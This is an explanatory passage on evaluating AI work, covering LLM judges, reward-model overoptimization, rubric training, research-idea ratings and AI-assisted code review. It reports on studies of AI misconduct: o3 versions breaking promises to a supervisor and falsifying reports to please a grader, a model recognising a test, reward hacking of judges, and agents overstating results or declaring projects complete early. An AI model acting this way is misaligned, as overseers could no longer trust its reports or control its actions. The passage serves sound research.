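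A judge with the same abilities can still do better if it has more to work with. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), such a judge can compare rival answers and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up a source for that claim, and use a list of checks based on earlier failures. The checklist can also reveal a requirement that every candidate missed.

Using a different model as the judge also helps, if it is different enough. Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

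### Training on the verdicts

Filtering a fixed set of answers does not change the model that generated them. When a developer trains the model on the judge's verdicts, it produces more of the kinds of answers the judge accepts, and the next round of filtering starts from this new mix.

Song and colleagues followed this process on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but the models solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. They had probably stopped producing some rare correct answers because they had not marked them as correct. Some of the apparent progress came from the models learning to write answers in the format the grader required.

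The same process can make an evaluator's mistakes more common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but contains a trick that makes it score higher than any answer without the trick. The coverage formula applies to these answers just as it does to good ones, so the chance that one appears and is selected is 1% with 10 candidates and 63% with 1,000. If each round of training doubled the odds of the trick, ten rounds would take it from one answer in 1,000 to about half.

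This can happen even when the generator isn't trying to fool the judge. Reddy and Karmakar asked a language model to write programs that would inflate a judge's score, and it failed. But when they selected the highest-scoring programs from a collection of honest attempts, some of the scores were far too high.

### When the score rises and quality falls

As in the bell-curve model of selection, random errors in a judge's scores slow progress without reversing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate by how much for a score that equals true quality plus unrelated noise, with both following bell curves. When the score rises by one point, true quality rises on average by

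**variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)**

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the judge makes another kind of error, such as a preference for long answers that works well among ordinary answers but fails among extremely long ones.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found such a reversal in an experiment that became the standard reference. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Measuring how this training affects true quality would have required a huge number of human judgments, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They also used that model to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models to imitate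 its choices.

They then optimised against the small reward models, either by choosing the highest-scoring of n answers or by *reinforcement learning*, which changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The small models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. When choosing among n answers, the gain in true quality followed

**gain = d × (α − βd)**

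Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write, and α and β are fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

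Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data helps. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

**√(the smaller of log M and K)**

Allowing the model to change more improves its answers until the change reaches about log M, where M is the number of human comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further improvement. The formula closely fitted the experimental results. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which increases the achievable gain by about 41%. A developer can raise this limit by collecting more human judgments, but each further improvement requires many more of them.

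New judgments help more when they are about the answers the generator currently produces. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, a model learned to write programs from the scores of a judge that was never updated. The scores rose, but the programs' quality, measured by running them, fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the same judge with results from running 10% of the programs, the final quality was six times higher. A computer can supply these results for programs, but a person would have to read short stories to judge them.

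### Rubrics for stories and health advice

For open-ended work, developers increasingly give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria a good answer should meet. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, first checked whether a small model could recognise its own better stories. Qwen3-4B wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, the external judge, preferred these choices to the model's average story. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

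So the model's verdicts contained useful information, but training on a fixed rubric soon stopped improving the stories. Their win rate against the original model's stories levelled off after a few hundred training steps, while the rubric score climbed almost to its maximum.

Motwani and colleagues then made two changes. The judge, a fixed copy of the original model, compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. The rubric began with one criterion and gained another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always counted for half of the reward, so the model had less time to find a shortcut for any one criterion.

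With these changes, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one writing benchmark, it beat the original model in 74% of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. On another, the two methods scored almost the same (80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training). The new method also improved answers to health questions.

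This is good evidence that a small model can become a better writer by judging itself. But people wrote or approved the criteria for good writing, and the human readers compared the trained model's writing only with the untrained model's. Changing the criteria reduces the reward for a shortcut, but it can't teach the model a quality that the rubric leaves out or that the judge can't recognise.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

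In the experiments with reward models, the generator could find answers that the judge overrated without having any representation of the judge. A more capable model may learn that its work is graded and use information about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

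This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. In a coding test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

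The researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that taught abilities but included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it learned from any of these documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise, even though the same documents said the company's leaders preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

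Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders or European law. Their choices between those other authorities changed much less, so the trend wasn't just a result of better learning from the documents. However, it was weaker and not entirely consistent on two of the four main sets of tasks. The versions lacked the safety training that a released model would get, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that customers used.

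Training a model to cheat on its tests also made it more reward-seeking on tasks that didn't involve cheating. For one choice of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Changing the rubric wouldn't solve this problem, because a reward-seeking model would follow the new rubric too. It would also do well on a safety test if it recognised the test and knew the approved answer. This is why Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in training documents instead of the instructions. When they stated the preferences openly, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

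## Research ideas from AI: ratings before and after the work is done

A research idea is harder to grade than a program or a short story, because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. An expert can rate a proposal in about an hour, but carrying it out can take months. Now that language models can write proposals by the thousand, researchers have started to check how well early ratings by people or other models predict the results of the work.

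### Thousands of ideas, ranked by a model

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the best-known test in two parts. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) wrote new ideas to compete with those from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the system looked up related papers and wrote about 4,000 short ideas. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200. The model expanded these into proposals, compared them in pairs and ranked them by how many comparisons they won.

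Expert reviewers then scored the ideas without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas were compared with only the ideas the model had ranked highest from a long list. The result shows that the generator and ranker together could produce proposals that experts found novel, but not that a typical AI idea was novel or that any of the AI ideas would work.

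### Carrying out 43 ideas

In the second part, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named topics they knew and received a random idea from one of them, but they weren't told whether it came from AI or a person. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Reviewers, who again didn't know the source, then scored the papers. The table compares average scores for the 43 ideas before and after the work.

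| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. Human ideas' scores on the other three measures barely changed. The difference between the changes in AI and human scores was statistically significant on all four measures.

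Reviewers of the proposals had often judged them favorably without knowing whether the ideas would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the experimental results, and they also noticed problems that few proposal reviewers had raised, such as high computing costs or missing comparisons with existing methods.

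Some AI proposals got high ratings for plans that were too ambitious. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this change to six AI ideas and no human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

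The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have noticed more similarities to earlier work once they saw the details. The overall score for the finished papers also correlated highly with all the other scores, so reviewers may have lowered every score when the results were disappointing.

The way the system chose its ideas may also have contributed. Picking the top few from about 200 by how good their proposals look favours ideas that seem better as proposals than they turn out to be. If the ranker scored highly the same features that the human reviewers liked, the reviewers would have overrated the same ideas. The human ideas did not go through this automated ranking.

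### What the sample cannot show

Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas after the work was done, but the experiment doesn't establish that they are better. With only 43 projects, differences of this size could be due to chance. The human lead in the overall score is statistically significant if all 181 reviews are treated as separate data points, but each project had four or five reviews, so they aren't independent. People carrying out human ideas also spent 19 hours longer on average, which may have helped, although reviewers rated code quality the same for both groups.

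All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and all the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. A newer model might produce better ideas, or just more persuasive proposals.

The averages also give little information about the best ideas, which matter most to a laboratory that can pursue only a few. Si and colleagues presented eight randomly selected projects in full. Among these, the best human idea scored 5.3 overall after the work was done, and the best AI idea scored 5.0.

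Within each group, scores before and after the work were mostly weakly correlated. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. In the bell-curve model, the gain from choosing the top-rated candidate is proportional to this correlation, so ranking promising proposals more finely may achieve very little. But the AI ideas had already passed the system's ranking, and correlations are usually weaker among candidates that have passed the same filter. Early ratings could still help discard the worst ideas.

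Trying an idea gives a better verdict than judging the proposal, but it costs far more. Participants earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and each review cost $50, so judging one idea this way cost nearly $2,900, not counting the computing. Testing 200 ideas on one topic would cost about $570,000. This is why developers would like a language model to judge the proposals.

### How well models match experts

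Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, tested 14 language models as judges against 105 computer scientists, who made more than 6,000 comparisons between pairs of AI-written proposals. Both proposals in a pair drew on the same earlier papers, and the experts didn't know which systems had written them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the experts on overall quality 72.56% of the time, compared with 50.57% for guessing. Most of the others scored between 62% and 66%. The models did worse on feasibility, where only three got above 60%.

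The experts were not a very reliable standard, since two who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. If each expert independently shared the field's general opinion slightly more than 68% of the time, two experts would agree about 57% of the time, and a judge that always gave the general opinion would match an individual expert only 68% of the time. Gemini's figure was higher than that, which suggests that it and the 56.8% treat ties differently, so comparing them can't show whether Gemini was better or worse than a second expert. Another statistic in the same study, which corrects for chance, also suggests that the experts agreed better than 56.8% implies.

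The experts had seen only proposals, so a judge that matched them perfectly would repeat any mistakes they made about untested ideas. The overall ratings in Ideation Arena were especially close to those for specificity, so experts seem to like concrete, detailed proposals, but a language model can add detail without improving the idea.

### Novelty and style

Models and experts can disagree strongly about which ideas are original. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) identified the research questions behind recent computer science papers. They gave language models the earlier papers that had inspired each question and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two LLM judges and two human experts compared GPT-5.5's best question with the paper's original question and decided which was less obvious.

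| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The models' preference for GPT-5.5 may be smaller than it looks, because five of its questions were compared with only one from the authors. If a judge scored all six at random, without ties, one of GPT-5.5's would come first 83% of the time.

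The experts' preference is harder to dismiss, because they chose the authors' question over the best of GPT-5.5's five. They might have recognised some questions, since the papers were among the most cited in their fields. But they also explained their preference by saying that many generated questions were narrow and too close to one of the background papers.

The way an idea is presented can also affect how judges rank it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a language model rewrite them, for example with more confidence or a grander vision. The rewriting altered 4.6% of the judges' top five and 15.9% of their top thirty. Every idea in a given ranking had the same style, so style could matter more in a real competition, where some proposals are boastful and others plain.

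The judges were also bad at noticing differences in substance. Ji and colleagues made some versions worse by adding flaws or removing supporting detail, and others better by adding information. On average, four general-purpose models scored the better version higher only 50.4% of the time. Telling them to watch out for style raised this to 55.1%. Adding a small model trained to detect style raised their average to 75.9%, though the small model may help less with kinds of rewriting it hasn't learned to recognise.

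### Comparing ideas with later papers

If an idea resembles research that later succeeded, it was probably worth trying. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used this reasoning to check a judge of research ideas without paying anyone to run experiments. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023. For half of them, the system started from an existing paper and looked up related work, and for the rest it received only the name of a topic.

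Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. An idea that closely resembled none of them scored zero. Otherwise, its score depended on how many citations the matching papers had and whether they had appeared at a leading conference.

An LLM judge gave the two sets of ideas almost identical average ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. But the ideas based on related work, which the judge had rated less novel, scored 2.5 times as high when compared with later papers (0.297 against 0.119). Jiang concludes that LLM judges reward ideas that sound new but don't anticipate real research.

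However, scoring ideas by whether they match published work rewards conformity, as Jiang acknowledges. An original idea that nobody pursued gets zero, even if it would have worked. This could explain why ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower. An idea that starts from a real paper may also read more like a paper and so match more easily. In Ideation Arena, experts didn't prefer systems whose proposals were closer to the paper that researchers had written from the same references.

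The scores are also less convincing as evidence of foresight because the model's training data ran until December 2023 and could have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. One of its most successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023. This doesn't explain the difference between the two sets, since the same model wrote both.

A smaller test compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. Li and Chen (2026) report in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that a judge reading only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs. Some of those rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no results to base the choice on.

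### Whole projects with a measurable goal

AI agents can now carry out research as well as propose it. When a program can measure the result, nobody has to rate the ideas. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five tasks from published machine-learning papers, with three attempts at each. Only one of the 15 attempts improved on the methods supplied at the start, but it also beat the human researchers' solution. Coverage with three attempts was therefore one task in five, and the measurements made it easy to identify the successful attempt.

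The research group Epoch AI gave newer models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the published method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

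The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could check these claims against the measured gains, but such a check is impossible in fields without an agreed measure, including parts of AI safety research.

A human researcher given the same assignment might have done badly too. The models were compared with a method that worked well enough to publish, and researchers who try to invent such methods and fail rarely write papers about it. The result shows that the models couldn't reliably produce a successful innovation on demand, but it doesn't show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

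Other evidence also points to a shortage of new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect asked several models to improve their results on a fixed metric without internet access. The better models chose experiments more sensibly and interpreted noisy results more carefully, but no run found a fundamentally new method.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared more than 11,000 published ideas with ideas that models generated from the same earlier work. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate pieces of existing work, compared with 12% of the human ones. Part of this difference may come from giving each model a handful of papers and asking for an idea, which encourages it to combine them. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, while nobody had filtered the models' ideas. Still,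 generating more ideas helps less when a model keeps proposing the same kind of project.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Much research has no numerical score for an AI system to improve, so a common test is to submit the system's papers to a conference. But reviewers are unreliable. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 submissions would be accepted 88% of the time.

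Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked researchers with unpublished papers to review AI agents' papers on the same questions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question from each of two unpublished papers, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and six days. They did all the engineering without help. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

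The reviewers were among the study's authors, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. With only two papers, the experiment can't show how often agents fail, but its detailed records help explain why these two projects failed.

The agents first proposed research directions much like the ones the researchers had followed. The reviewers found these ideas impressive, according to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and took the negative results as proof that the ideas didn't work. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that neither spent half of its budget, and that one declared the project complete seven hours early.

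In the accept-or-reject model, this is a low true-accept rate. The agents probably discarded good candidates because their experiments were too weak to justify a verdict. A longer list of ideas wouldn't have helped much if the agents had tested every idea in the same way.

The agents judged their finished papers more accurately. They had other AI tools review the drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. These reviews identified many of the problems the researchers later pointed out. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments or starting again. At this stage they knew the work was inadequate but couldn't think how to fix it, which is a failure of generation.

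So the models lacked both ideas and judgment, at different points. The original researchers' scores suggest that originality wasn't the main problem, because they rated it at least as highly as each paper's quality, clarity or significance. In the Epoch AI test, the models had a number to aim for and still didn't find a method close to the human one. Better judgment about which experiments to run might have helped there too, but a better evaluator of finished methods would not have.

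### When trying an idea becomes cheap

If agents can do the engineering, laboratories may no longer have to choose ideas by their proposals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. An idea that takes a person 103 hours to carry out is a much longer job, but each part an agent can do reduces the work people must do to test it.

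Kirgis and colleagues' agents show how a cheap test can go wrong. Suppose an agent's quick experiment rejects four out of five good ideas, while a careful experiment accepts them all. The laboratory would then need to test five times as many ideas to find the same number of good ones. Even if the quick experiment accepted no more bad ideas than the careful one, it would save money only if generating and testing each idea cost less than a fifth of what it would with the careful experiment.

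## Software: AI writes the code and people review it

Software should be among the easiest kinds of work to judge, because a computer can test a program in minutes. At most software companies, another programmer also reads each change before it goes into the product, a step called *code review*. The author submits the change as a *pull request*, and the reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for a different version. AI has made changes much faster to write but not much faster to review, so reviewers' time may limit output even when their judgment is good.

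### What reviewers look for

Many faults don't affect the outputs that unit tests check. A website that stores its customers' passwords as readable text can pass every test of its login page. A new function may work perfectly but duplicate one that a colleague wrote last year, so somebody may later fix a bug in one copy and miss it in the other. Reviewers can also ask whether the change is a good idea, and whether its tests check anything useful, which matters more when the same AI wrote the code and the tests. Review also teaches someone besides the author how the code works.

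### When changes arrive faster than reviews

If a team has five reviewers who each spend two hours a day on reviews that take half an hour each, they can handle 20 changes a day. If programmers submit 16 changes a day, the reviewers keep up. If AI doubles that to 32, the backlog grows by 12 a day. After 20 working days, 240 changes are waiting, and a new one waits 12 days for review. Making the reviewers more accurate would not shorten the queue.

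Delays grow even before the team reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average number of days between submission and verdict is

**1 / (changes the team can review per day − changes submitted per day)**

With 16 changes a day, that is a quarter of a day. With 19 it is a whole day, and with 20 or more the backlog grows without limit. To handle 32 changes a day, the team would have to cut each review to less than 19 minutes, hire at least four more reviewers, let more than 12 changes a day through without human review, or ask programmers to submit less.

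### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into the product each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI was writing about 90% of them.

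AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The main estimate of AI's effect, which comes from comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, is a rise of about 46%. Two stricter methods give an average effect of 14–18%, but they tend to understate effects that grow with experience, as this one seemed to.

Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company coped.

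| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total more than tripled, so these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The number with a written human comment still grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment. One would expect this if each reviewer has a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

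Careful review also became slower. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. Among pull requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at the worst point, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the whole company shrank sooner because more changes skipped careful review.

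The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Lighter review therefore didn't cause a sudden drop in quality. But programmers revert a change only when they notice a fault and would rather remove the change than repair it, so the revert rate doesn't measure security holes that nobody has found, or code that works but will be hard to modify.

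The hit rate helps explain why less review might do little immediate damage. If 95% of changes are sound before review, approving everything gives a 95% success rate, and a perfect reviewer could add only five percentage points. At this company, developers had merged 91% of pull requests even before the surge, so reviewers seldom rejected anything outright. They probably contributed much of their value through comments, which became rarer.

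By April 2026, the company was also spending $856 a month per active developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. At $80 an hour, half an hour of review by an engineer would cost $40.

### An earlier trial that found a slowdown

In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. METR's volunteers were working on mature projects, and He and colleagues suggest that the age of the code may partly explain why their own results differed. In the parts of the company's code created since 2022, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older parts the increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The METR trial also used the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how fast people work with current agents.

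### More code than releases

Users benefit from new code only when somebody releases it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. AI increased *commits*, which are small batches of saved changes, by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%.

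The table shows the increase at each stage for autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and for supervised agents, which edit files and run programs as the person watches. The prediction for autocomplete comes from the economic model described below.

| | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, measured | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
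| Autocomplete, predicted | – | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Supervised agents, measured | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If output at one stage grows by a factor G while human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage grows by the factor

**(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

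Even if AI wrote an unlimited amount of code, this factor could not exceed 1.59, so the next stage would grow by at most 59%. Demirer and colleagues chose the numbers in the formula to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is less impressive. The results for supervised agents are more informative. These agents nearly tripled the number of files that developers changed, far more than the limit allows, presumably because they also do some of the work at later stages. So AI can ease a human bottleneck if it helps with the work at that stage.

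The model doesn't show that code review is the bottleneck, because the human effort in the model also includes deciding what to build, combining the parts and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues also infer the bottleneck from the pattern of increases instead of timing anyone's reviews.

Other things could also produce a gap between 180% for commits and 30% for releases. The commit figure includes commits by unsupervised agents, and the study gives no separate release figure for those agents. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The release figure covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool, which excludes most of the sample. These developers were probably more active than average, and supervised agents raised commits by only 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active quarter.

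Some of the new code may also not have reached a release yet, since the study followed people for only about seven months after they adopted a tool. And a project that releases monthly may put more improvements into each release without releasing more often.

App stores also show a gap between how much software is published and how much people use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Users may have trouble finding the good new apps, or most of the additional apps may not be worth using, in which case better app ideas would help more than faster review.

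### Half a million lines in 11 days

Reviewers have less to do when a good test suite exists before the AI starts work. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, was written in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 45 working weeks to read that much code.

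A translation is unusually easy to test, because the new program should do what the old one did. Bun's developers had written its tests before the translation began, so Claude could not fit the tests to its own mistakes. In an announcement quoted on bubbles.town, Sumner reported that the Rust version passed the existing test suite on every platform and kept the same architecture. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Sumner also used trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer sets out to find faults.

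Claude Code has run on the new version since June 17, 2026, and Willison quotes Sumner's comment that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but a badly broken translation would have been hard to hide from so many users. Rare faults in behaviour that no test covers could take much longer to appear.

Most programming, such as adding a feature, differs from translation because no older program already does the right thing. Somebody therefore has to decide what the tests should require.

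### Too many reports about curl

Open-source maintainers face the opposite situation, because strangers can send them as much work as they like. curl is a free program for transferring data, included in Windows and macOS. From 2019 its small team paid people who reported security flaws. The payments led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on curl founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se.

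The payments ended on January 31, 2026, because people were using AI to send in invented flaws. A false report took its sender a few minutes and might win a reward, while disproving it could take the maintainers hours. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports that Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He then tried bans, which people could evade by opening new accounts. In March 2026, curl went back to accepting reports through the HackerOne platform, but it still paid nothing for them, according to *curl security moves again* (2026) on daniel.haxx.se.

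Reports kept coming after curl ended the rewards, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote that they were arriving at a little over twice the previous year's rate. In one week, curl received seven and confirmed one. But AI-written reports were also getting better, and reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring.

This has not made the maintainers' work easier. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the reported flaw. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, and eleven of those problems still needed fixing when Stenberg wrote. A higher hit rate normally makes good candidates easier to find, but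 here somebody must also write or check a fix for each one.

The maintainers can't safely ignore the reports either. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same service found a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two flaws in this severity class since 2021. The report included a complete demonstration, and the team confirmed it within hours. Good evidence from the generator can make evaluation much faster, although Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are usually far too long.

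### Why checking wears people out

In July 2026, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg writes that within days they felt relieved and went back to reviewing contributions they liked and working on neglected parts of the code. He called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. By October the key maintainers were overloaded again. daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains a new policy of handling the less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge and fix them. The policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

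Maintainers can't easily stop checking reports, because the next one might be serious, but they also struggle to keep checking well when most are not. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Reading code is more varied, but research on automation also warns that people come to rely too much on a system when they can't keep up with supervising it, and He and colleagues see the same danger in code review. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 AI-written changes has good reason to read the next one less carefully, even though it may contain a fault.

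### Letting AI review the code

If people can't read code fast enough, AI could review it too. The computer scientist Monperrus argues that this is the only stable arrangement. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker".

Results from the company that doubled its output give him some support, since the share of changes that were reverted didn't rise as AI took over much of the reviewing. But the company had no comparison group without AI reviewers, and He and colleagues didn't measure how many faults those reviewers found. The code may have been good enough to need little review. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, since language-model judges accept more wrong answers when these resemble their own.

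AI reviewers shorten the queue only if they reduce the time people spend reviewing. In the earlier example, the team can read 20 of the 32 changes submitted each day. An AI that comments on all 32 doesn't help if a person still spends half an hour on each. It has to make human reviews shorter or approve more than 12 changes a day on its own. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically.

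He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A new button colour is a better candidate for skipping it than a new way of storing passwords. Even if the AI makes no more mistakes than a person would, skipping review will leave fewer employees who know how the product works. Employees may need that knowledge when an AI agent can't repair the product.

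## Alignment research done by AI: whether people can tell good work from bad

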